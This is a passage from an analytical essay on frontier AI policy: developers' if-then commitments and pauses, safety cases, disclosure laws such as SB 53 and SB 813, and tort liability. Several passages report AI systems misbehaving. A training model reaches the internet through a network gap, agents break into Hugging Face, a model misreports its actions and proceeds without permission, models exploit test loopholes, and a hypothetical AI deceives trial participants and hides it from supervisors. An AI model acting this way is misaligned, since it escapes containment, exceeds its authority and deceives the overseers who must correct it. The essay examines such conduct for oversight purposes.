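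OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was a harder test because it approached "Critical", the level above High. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

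On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's confinement and ran commands on the computer. It had also used two unknown flaws during a test that didn't require any. If OpenAI had waited for this proof, its staff would have spent more than three weeks working with a Critical model under weaker controls. The precaution caused some delay, and in this case the suspicion was correct.

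Despite the designation, OpenAI judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and planned to release Astra broadly, though only a small group of testers would get its advanced cyber abilities at first. The company's earlier rules were stricter on paper. As Karnofsky describes them, OpenAI could release only models that scored "medium" or below after accounting for safeguards, and could not further develop a model that still scored Critical. Both versions of the rules depend on OpenAI's own judgement of how well its safeguards work.

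The published figures partly support that judgement. On a set of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. That is a large improvement, but if each attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who made ten would still have a better than even chance of getting at least one answer. OpenAI relies on further filters and on monitoring suspicious accounts to catch what the model lets through. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards may also interrupt ordinary users' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

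### The promise to stop

The fifth step, stopping when the safeguards are not ready, makes an if-then commitment a form of precaution and more than a plan for adding filters. Anthropic originally committed to this step. Its first policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* confirms that the pledge covered both development and release. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge and made narrower promises instead.

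Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level of capability can make such an argument themselves, it must match their precautions before going on. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to wait if it is in a close race with a careless rival or doesn't know how careful its rivals are.

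Anthropic's main reason for not keeping its pledge is that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but ambiguous test results made a weak case for action and the political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards it expected to need later may be beyond any single company. RAND, an American research institute, considers it "currently not possible" to protect a model's weights against the most capable state hackers. Anthropic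 could have kept its pledge by defining the future safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, and it deserves some credit for refusing to.

Critics saw a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders now expect Anthropic to make some effort, but none that would much interfere with its business, and that some consider all such commitments worthless. If the company best known for safety will not bind itself, others have less reason to. Any developer, even a careless one, can make the same argument about careless rivals. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused and less careful developers moved ahead, had not yet arisen.

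Karnofsky anticipated this difficulty in 2024 and suggested that companies include an escape clause, releasing them from the commitment if someone who wasn't following it came close to building a more capable model. Anthropic's new policy looks similar but reverses the default. A company that knows little about its rivals would have to keep its commitment under an escape clause, but it may continue under the new policy, which requires delay only when the company has strong evidence about them. Anthropic therefore applies precaution when it is unsure what its model can do, but not when it is unsure what its competitors are doing.

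A related complaint is that developers move the thresholds as their models approach them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines that people in 2020 would have promised to pause if an AI system appeared to deceive its makers or faked good behaviour, and argues that models have now done such things or nearly done them. Anthropic's record partly supports the complaint. In October 2024 it decided that reaching its original threshold for a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help would prompt more testing rather than stricter safeguards. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards, it exempted itself from having to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model's weights.

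Anthropic gave reasons for both changes. It now thought that the first threshold was too low, and that criminals were more likely to get dangerous advice by tricking a released model than by stealing its weights. These reasons may be sound. Nobody should expect a rule written in 2020 or 2023 to fit models that did not yet exist, and Karnofsky described the early commitments as experiments. But a commitment that a company can revise alone gives outsiders little assurance, because they cannot easily tell whether the company has learned something or merely found the old rule inconvenient.

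### Pauses outside the thresholds

OpenAI, which had been less closely associated with the promise to pause than Anthropic, paused repeatedly in the second half of 2026. In July, agents it was testing on cyberattacks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI cut back what models in its research systems could do. Then, for two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful actions) on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the break-in and to early signs that Astra might be Critical. The company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

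On 20 September a research model in training exploited a gap in OpenAI's network settings to reach the internet, where it queried a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. At the end of the month it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

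thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, finds these reasons compelling and praises OpenAI for being open about them, but expects the same thing to keep happening because companies release new models too quickly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the cancellation more mildly as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. He has a point, and it limits what outsiders can conclude. A model that misreports its actions and oversteps its instructions is a poor product, so withholding it reveals little about whether OpenAI would withhold a dangerous model that customers wanted. The August measures are better evidence of restraint. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring a model takes about a fifth as much computation again as running it.

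These events also show a gap in the original scheme. An if-then commitment is based on what a model could do if somebody wanted it to, which suits misuse well. In the September incident and with GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI stopped because of what models did without anyone asking. Good results also do not necessarily carry over from one model to the next. OpenAI ran tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests and Astra in none, yet Astra's intended successor was worse at staying within its authority. In August, OpenAI concluded that it needed to go beyond its existing framework of thresholds.

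### Safety cases before training

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers make a safety case before a training run may continue. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. The developer states a claim, for example that a model in training cannot cause serious harm outside the laboratory, divides it into smaller claims about isolation, monitoring and the model's behaviour, and supplies evidence for each.

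Requiring a safety case moves the burden of proof to the developer. A simple threshold allows the developer to continue unless tests give cause for concern, whereas under a safety case it must stop unless it can give a good argument for continuing, which is much closer to strong precaution. Anthropic moved in a similar direction in 2024, when it began to require an argument that a model was still far from a threshold. In 2026 it replaced its lists of controls for future models with a recommendation that all developers in the industry make a "strong argument" for safety.

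By 18 November OpenAI had put part of its proposal into practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, use by OpenAI's staff, and release), with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During training the company cannot yet rely on the model to behave well, so it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It can also cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

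The September incident shows how a safety case can fail. If OpenAI had written one the day before and relied on network isolation, one of its premises would have been false, and nobody would have known until a model found the gap. Safety cases therefore need several independent lines of defence and reviewers who look hard for mistakes. Making a sound safety case will become harder as AI systems do more of the research behind the evidence. Anthropic warns that developers may eventually have to consider whether a model has manipulated the results they use to judge its safety.

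At OpenAI, an internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. thezvi isn't sure the proposal would be enough, but thinks it would be a great improvement if OpenAI carried it out in full. A company that judges its own safety case has an obvious interest in finding it persuasive. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must make such a case and whether it is adequate. Karnofsky likewise expected if-then commitments to need outside auditors and eventually the force of law. OpenAI now accepts part of this view. Lehane (2026) writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company wants Congress to pass mandatory safety rules based on capabilities.

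Anthropic has meanwhile gone further than its weakened policy requires. It clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit (Anthropic, 2026). On 30 November it announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It is also working on a policy for the speed of research, which thresholds for individual models do not control. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that it intends to publish the policy in January. A voluntary pause may reduce the danger as much as a promised one, but competitors and the public cannot count on the company to pause again.

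## The case for disclosure and monitoring first

Halts and thresholds both depend on knowing what AI systems can do, and the companies that build them hold much of that knowledge. Supporters of disclosure and monitoring therefore want governments to start by making developers test their models, publish what they find and report what goes wrong. Governments would then have better evidence for later decisions about bans or safeguards.

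Starting with disclosure and monitoring is a response to what Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while researchers need time to collect evidence about their effects. A government that acts early may entrench rules that turn out to be useless or even harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, including nominees of over 30 countries, and they recommend no particular policy. They describe the evidence as good for harms from AI-generated media and for weaknesses in software, but limited to modelling, laboratory studies and theory for dangers that may come with future capabilities. The dilemma is therefore worst for some of the harms that would be hardest to undo.

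### The demand for evidence

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the most advanced AI models. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers to write protocols for preventing catastrophes, submit their safety plans to the state's attorney general, and be able to turn off any model they directly controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

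Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that any California law of this kind must rest on "empirical evidence and science". He objected that the bill selected models by their cost and the computation used to train them. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he argued, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security", while a large model would face strict standards even for trivial tasks. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Yet he agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

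Most of Newsom's reasons for the veto concern which systems the bill covered, though critics often treat it as a demand for proof of harm. If a law misses dangerous small models, that is a reason for a broader law. He did not specify how much evidence would justify one.

Other opponents of early regulation were more direct. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several of their statements. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants to keep the existing rules until researchers understand the marginal risk of AI. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors ask for a "high evidentiary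 standard" before governments commit heavily to a policy. They want researchers to list the ways AI could cause harm, study the marginal risk of each, list possible remedies, and plan which to use in which circumstances.

Marginal risk is the risk AI adds to what people could already do without it. Suppose 2 in 100 people who try to make a dangerous virus succeed with textbooks and a search engine, and 3 in 100 succeed with a model's help. The model accounts for only one of those three successes. Restricting it would prevent that one, whereas tighter control over the sale of synthetic DNA might prevent all three. A government that looked only at the total would overestimate what it could achieve by regulating AI.

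This argument works well for misuse, because we have some idea of what people could do before AI. It helps much less with loss of control, because older software did not evade its operators. All of that risk is new, so there is no earlier record to compare it with. Even for misuse, the measurements come slowly and may not resolve much, as with Anthropic's laboratory trial in biology.

Waiting for scientists to agree would take longer still. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, found no established process for reaching consensus on AI policy. He proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, create one modelled on the United Nations' climate panel, which publishes a major assessment about every five years, a longer period than ChatGPT has existed. He accepts that consensus tends to form slowly and proposes pursuing it more vigorously in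 response.

### How the evidence gets skewed

Casper and colleagues argue that governments will consistently neglect some kinds of risk if they apply a high standard to the evidence that happens to exist.

One reason to start with disclosure is that companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that occasionally threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but did not publish a report on the technical and managerial choices behind it. The assistant could not directly harm anyone, but researchers lost a chance to learn how a commercial model had gone wrong. Before 2020, developers of leading systems commonly shared their code and methods, but they have since become more secretive.

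Another reason is that some harms are easier to measure than others. Researchers can easily detect openly hostile statements about a group of people, but a model trained to avoid them may still express the same prejudice in subtler ways. Harms without precedent leave no data at all. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986, and those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. At 95% confidence, nine successful flights alone are compatible with a disaster on more than one flight in four.

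Technology companies also employ or fund many of the people who study AI. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS in 2023. Casper and colleagues cite a review of 100 influential machine-learning papers, which found that the papers emphasised technical performance far more often than users' rights or ethical principles. This is a problem for the plan to build a consensus at NeurIPS, a conference that depends heavily on industry money. Bommasani acknowledges the problem but thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage it.

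However, not all of these biases lead people to underestimate danger. A researcher may get more attention for an alarming result than for a reassuring one, and a company may like the public to think its product is powerful. The biases are a reason to trust the existing evidence less and to collect better evidence, but they do not show that the true risk is higher than it appears.

### Is AI like tobacco?

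Casper and colleagues point out that people also demanded more evidence in earlier debates, often in bad faith. On tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, industries promoted research that cast doubt on the danger, then told governments it was too early to act. Casper and colleagues illustrate the similarity by printing three anonymous statements, which are hard to tell apart, and asking readers to guess their origin. One comes from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from the Lofgren letter against SB 1047, and one from a 1990 paper against climate action.

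The paper also reports that five of the 17 people behind the 2024 appeal for a high evidentiary standard had ties to companies that they did not disclose in it. They included Meta's vice president of AI research and co-founders of several AI firms. (The group has since published a list of its members' company ties.)

Like the tobacco companies, AI developers can profit from delay and hold much of the relevant evidence. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, described a demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay". This is a good reason to ask who benefits when somebody calls for more research.

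The comparison fails in other respects. By 1965 researchers had already linked smoking to lung cancer in large studies of patients, and the industry was disputing those findings. Nobody has comparable findings about catastrophes caused by AI. The heads of three leading AI companies have also signed a public warning about extinction, and tobacco executives did nothing similar. The historical examples all come from disputes in which the danger turned out to be real, so they leave out people who prevented a pointless ban by asking for evidence. The same words can be sensible in one dispute and dishonest in another, so the similarity of the three statements does not settle which kind of dispute this is.

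*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested a related suspicion, that companies gain power over regulators by overwhelming them with technical information. It analysed 2,664 comments submitted to American federal agencies about AI. Comments from government bodies, universities, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. About half of the business comments referred to the company's own work, but other groups also cited their own work, and the differences between groups were not statistically reliable.

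The businesses, then, do not seem to be flooding regulators with studies, at least not in this way. They seem to present less evidence than their opponents, even though industry calls for evidence-based policy. Tran and colleagues suspect that these calls may be a delaying tactic, but their data cannot establish motives, and counting citations does not measure how good the evidence is or whether it influenced anyone. Companies can also exert influence in other ways, such as lobbying and testifying to Congress.

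### Process before substance

Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of rule. *Substantive regulation* limits what developers may build, release or do, and *process regulation* governs how they work and what they must document or report. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a compulsory nutrition label is a process rule. Knowing little about a product may be a reason to postpone a ban, because a mistaken ban deprives people of something useful for no benefit, but it is a poor reason to postpone record-keeping, because the records are how we would learn more.

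The paper proposes 15 objectives, and a government could adopt any of them without first deciding which AI risks are most serious. They can be grouped by what they are for:

| Purpose | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Knowing who is building what | Registration of models; basic information about each model and its intended use; records of computing resources |
| Finding dangers before they cause harm | The developer's own risk assessment; an independent assessment; a plan to reduce risks |
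| Noticing harm in use | Monitoring after release; incident reports; labels on AI-generated content |
| Checking that defences exist | Records of security measures; records of shutdown procedures |
| Making the information count | Government AI institutes; access to the documents for the public and regulators; comparison of developers' documents in court; protection for whistleblowers |

According to the same paper, by February 2025 the European Union had adopted nine of these in full and five in part. The United States had fully adopted only one, a government AI institute.

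The distinction partly answers Newsom's objection to thresholds based on cost and computation. A badly chosen threshold can do real damage if exceeding it means a ban, but if it only means registering the model, the worst result is usually that a harmless company fills in some forms. The threshold would still miss dangerous small models, as Newsom said, but the government would know more than it does without a register.

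Casper and colleagues reply to two objections. The first is that 15 sets of duties would be too burdensome. They answer that process rules usually cost far less than substantive ones, and that major developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to meet the most demanding of these duties. This is convincing for the largest companies, but a small developer would find an independent assessment much harder to pay for, so much depends on where the government sets the threshold for which developers are covered.

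The second objection is that disclosure leads to overreach, because officials will use the information to justify restrictions or lawsuits. The paper answers that this would happen only if the information persuaded the people who make the decisions, and that it would be strange to protect a democracy from facts about what it consumes. This is right in principle, but it assumes that officials interpret the facts sensibly. A rise in reported incidents may only mean that more people are using AI or that reporting has improved, and a nervous legislature could still respond with a ban. A government could also make the opposite mistake and assume that collecting reports has dealt with the problem.

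Process rules can also restrict what companies do. A company that must complete an independent assessment before releasing a model has to wait for the assessors to finish. If it also needs their approval, the rule works as a licensing requirement. Anyone who supports disclosure because it restricts nothing should therefore check what happens when a report is late or unfavourable.

After his veto, Newsom asked three scholars to lead a study of how California should govern AI, and Bommasani became one of its lead writers. Their conclusions are close to the list of 15. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend "trust but verify", in which companies publish information about their models and outsiders check it. They want legal protection for whistleblowers and for independent researchers who test models, a system for reporting harm after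 release, and thresholds that officials can revise. They count modelling, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, along with harms that have already occurred.

The two camps agree about disclosure much more than their slogans suggest. They still disagree, mainly about how much evidence a government needs before it restricts anything. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* mentioned registration and incident reporting but gave regulators no definite role. More recently, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a summary of what AI researchers in many countries agree on, urged governments to set up reporting by frontier developers.

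### What monitoring can detect

Through registration, a government learns who has developed a large model, even if the company intends to use it only internally. Registration reveals little about what the model can do, and it misses anyone who trains a model below the threshold or doesn't register.

Testing before release can reveal a dangerous ability while the developer can still withhold the model. This is especially valuable for open-weight models, which nobody can recall. But Bengio and colleagues warn of an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. Models now more often distinguish tests from ordinary use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Tests also miss rare failures. A model that does something dangerous once in 10,000 interactions has about a 90% chance of not doing it in 1,000 trials. Over a million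 interactions a day, it would do it about 100 times.

Developers can catch some of these failures by monitoring models in use, for example by noticing a suspicious series of questions before anyone is hurt. They cannot monitor an open-weight model running on somebody else's computer, and outsiders currently learn very little from the monitoring that developers do. Bommasani notes that even basic evidence about what people use these models for is still scarce.

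Collecting incident reports from many companies can show that the same fault keeps recurring. But somebody has to realise that AI was involved and report it, and by then the harm has often happened. That delay is acceptable for fraud or bad advice, since regulators can use the early cases to prevent later ones, but the first engineered epidemic might itself be the catastrophe. Reports of near misses would be more useful for that risk, but companies have little reason to volunteer them.

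Whistleblowers can expose test results a company has hidden or a safety promise it has broken. But they can report only what they know, so an employee who had not noticed the gap in OpenAI's network settings could not have warned anyone about it.

Amodei's first step towards pacing would place evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to an employee's. These embedded evaluators could follow a model through training and internal use, stages at which most of the other methods reveal little. Anthropic has committed to such access, and the news agency ANI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised to match it.

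An embedded evaluator depends on the company for access, and after months in its offices may come to see things as its staff do. The arrangement would be much stronger if evaluators could publish unfavourable findings, or at least take them to a regulator, without the company's permission. Under a voluntary programme, they have that right only if the company grants it.

None of these methods stops a dangerous model. Like pacing, they help only if warning signs appear before irreversible harm. Someone must also recognise the signs and have the power to act, so governments that start with monitoring should decide in advance how they will respond.

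### What the law requires

On 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires large frontier developers to write, follow and publish a safety framework. Many of the companies affected have their headquarters in the state (Nolan, 2025). The law also lets companies and the public report potential critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, protects whistleblowers who reveal significant dangers, allows the attorney general to seek civil penalties from companies that do not comply, and has a state department recommend updates every year (California Governor's Office, 2025).

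SB 53 mostly regulates process. The state can penalise a developer for failing to publish a framework, but the developer largely decides what level of risk to accept. The law still goes further than the voluntary policies that preceded it, because developers must now carry out the frameworks they publish.

California added a law on independent audits, SB 813, in September 2026. To encourage developers to take part, the March 2025 version of State Senator Jerry McNerney's bill would have given them immunity from civil claims for harm caused by AI systems that a private organisation had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By May, the bill offered only a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)*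 (2025).

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains neither protection. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The law also doesn't require any developer to have an audit. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for designating expert auditors, known as independent verification organisations. These auditors may accept payment from the companies they assess, but the payment must not depend on the result, and the companies must not control the auditors' conclusions.

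The immunity would have given developers a strong incentive to seek certification, and also to look for a lenient certifier. Removing it avoids that problem but leaves developers with less reason to request an audit. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive. Senator McNerney's office describes SB 813 as the first law of its kind in the nation and says it starts on 1 January. It may take some years to tell whether SB 813 works, since an auditor's first annual report is due no sooner than 12 months after its designation.

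Other American states have taken up similar ideas. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues noted that lawmakers in Illinois and New York were considering bills that combined published safety protocols with yearly outside audits. New York has since passed its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). WXXI News reported in October 2026 that developers would have to start registering in November.

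The European Union's AI Act covers more of the 15 objectives than any other system Casper and colleagues compared. The objectives it covers include registration, risk assessment and incident reporting. Much of the information goes only to regulators, which protects trade secrets but prevents outside researchers from checking it. The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing by the think tank BISI on the report by Bengio and his colleagues.

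The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is different because it is voluntary. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. These measures resemble some of the duties that legislators have considered, and they could produce useful information if the companies carry them out. But no court can enforce the accord, which Trump himself described as "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

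## The case for making developers liable

Most disclosure laws let developers decide how much risk to accept. Supporters of liability want developers to pay the people their systems injure. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, even if no regulator has noticed the danger.

Suppose the company with the conflicting virus tests would earn an extra $300 million by releasing its model next month rather than next year, and that an early release carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an epidemic that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion. If the company bears none of it, it will release the model. If it bears all of it, it will wait or look for a cheaper way to reduce the danger. The government does not need to know whether the best safeguard is a filter, a list of vetted users or a longer test, because the company has a reason to find out. The law professor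 Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would make liability the main instrument of AI policy for this reason. (Tort law is the part of the law that lets injured people claim compensation.)

Liability also avoids some of the dispute about evidence, since nobody has to prove the danger before a company acts on it. But how cautious the company is will depend on its own estimate of the risk. If its managers believe the chance of an epidemic is one in a billion, the prospect of a lawsuit will hardly affect them.

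### Negligence and strict liability

A developer is *negligent* if it fails to take the care a reasonably careful person would take in the same situation. Under *strict liability*, it must pay for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. American courts apply negligence to most accidents but strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger.

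Under negligence, victims of the epidemic would have to show that the company should have acted differently, for instance by finishing its study before the release. Showing that its rivals were just as careless would not necessarily excuse the company. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary safety standards already have legal force in the United States, because courts consider what practice is reasonable, not merely what is common.

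Weil prefers strict liability because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe. Under negligence law, a victim may be unable to name a precaution that would have prevented the injury, and a developer that follows established practice has little reason to look for better safeguards. Strict liability would let the developer save money by inventing them.

Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), thinks this underestimates negligence. If nobody can make a model safe, releasing it may itself be negligent. Pennsylvania's supreme court ruled similarly on medicines in 2014, holding that a drug company breaches its duty of care by knowingly selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.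 His argument is strongest when one company takes a risk that others refuse. If every leading company has released a similar model, a jury may find it harder to call the release unreasonable.

### Four conditions

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal economist Steven Shavell identified four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

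Developers usually know more than officials about their own models, which favours liability. Their advantage is smaller for catastrophic risks, because developers do not understand these well either, and a government may know more about terrorists or about faults that several companies share. Administrative costs also favour liability to some extent, because courts have to act only after an injury, whereas a regulator must inspect careful and careless developers alike.

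The other two considerations favour regulation. No company could pay for a catastrophe that cost trillions of dollars, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Even after a smaller disaster, the victims might not find out whether the attackers had used a model, or which one.

Shavell concluded that liability suits ordinary accidents, while activities that seriously threaten health or the environment need direct regulation. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) presents a mathematical model in which neither works perfectly alone, because regulators lack information and injurers may not be sued or may be unable to pay. In this model, using both is generally better. The result applies well to catastrophic AI harm. Liability can encourage developers to use what they know, but it is weakest at deterring the harms that most worry advocates of precaution.

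### When the damage exceeds the firm

Lawyers call an injurer "judgment proof" if it cannot pay what it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses this problem for people and firms whose assets are smaller than the harm they might do. A firm worth $5 billion can lose at most $5 billion, so it has no financial reason to treat a $200 billion disaster as worse than a $5 billion one.

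Ramakrishnan imagines such a firm choosing between three safety programmes when the possible disaster would cost $200 billion. The table shows each programme's cost plus the remaining expected loss, first as a strictly liable firm would count it and then for society as a whole.

| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Total for the firm | Total for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
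| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but the basic one is cheapest for the firm. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule gives better incentives here, because a firm that takes enough care may owe nothing. If the courts accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the firm can adopt it for $50 million in total, less than the $60 million it would otherwise expect to lose. But if the courts demand the comprehensive programme, the firm would still do better to choose the basic one and risk bankruptcy. So in this example negligence can lead the firm to choose the advanced programme, but not the comprehensive one, which is the safest.

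The prospect of bankruptcy can also make a developer more reckless. A company that has caused one disaster may take further risks before it loses the resulting lawsuit, hoping to earn enough to survive. Ramakrishnan worries that a developer in this position would race even faster to build superhuman AI.

### Paying for near misses

Weil proposes collecting the money before the catastrophe. When an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done far more, he would have the court add *punitive damages*, a sum on top of compensation, for the larger disaster that did not happen.

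In his example, a company lets an AI system run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces participants and hides this from its human supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. A court finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. It therefore awards each participant another $20 million.

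This calculation leaves out one step. The developer pays the extra damages only if the near miss occurs, so the court must also divide by the probability of the near miss. Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of harm:

- The expected catastrophic harm is $10 trillion ÷ 10,000, or $1 billion.
- If a near miss has a 1 in 100 chance, the extra damages must be $1 billion × 100, or $100 billion.

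Only then does the developer, when deciding whether to use the system, expect to pay $1 billion on average. If the near miss in Weil's clinical trial also had a 1 in 100 chance of happening, the extra damages would have to be $200 billion rather than $2 billion.

In a case over the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, a court would have to estimate how likely OpenAI's testing had been to lead to something much worse, such as an attack on a power grid. Weil replies that a regulator must make similar estimates with less information, because the jury at least knows how the system failed. That is true, but a jury can learn very little from a single failure about a probability as small as 1 in 10,000. If its estimate were ten times too high, it would award $1 trillion instead of $100 billion, whereas a regulator could correct a mistaken rule before enforcing it again.

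Existing American law is also an obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and the US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be constitutional. Weil's example uses a multiple of 200. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of a longer paper, adds that there is no precedent for basing the award on harm that never happened. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to change these rules.

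Even with the right legislation, the scheme would fail if catastrophes came without near misses. A system that hid its intentions until it could succeed would give nobody a reason to sue beforehand. Developers might also learn to prevent small, embarrassing failures without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil accepts both points. He would award the extra damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk.

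### Insurance and the nuclear precedent

A judgment of $100 billion would bankrupt many developers, so they may be unable to pay in full for near misses as well as catastrophes. Weil therefore wants legislatures to require developers to carry liability insurance before they train or deploy advanced systems, with more coverage for more dangerous capabilities. An insurer that accepts a 1 in 100 chance of paying $100 billion must charge at least $1 billion to break even on average. The developer then pays for the expected harm in advance, even if it never causes a near miss.

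Insurance would also change the choice in Ramakrishnan's example. If the firm had to insure against the whole $200 billion, a fair premium would be $2 billion with the basic programme and $200 million with the comprehensive one. The comprehensive programme would then be the cheapest. A sceptical insurer could also correct for managers who underestimate the danger.

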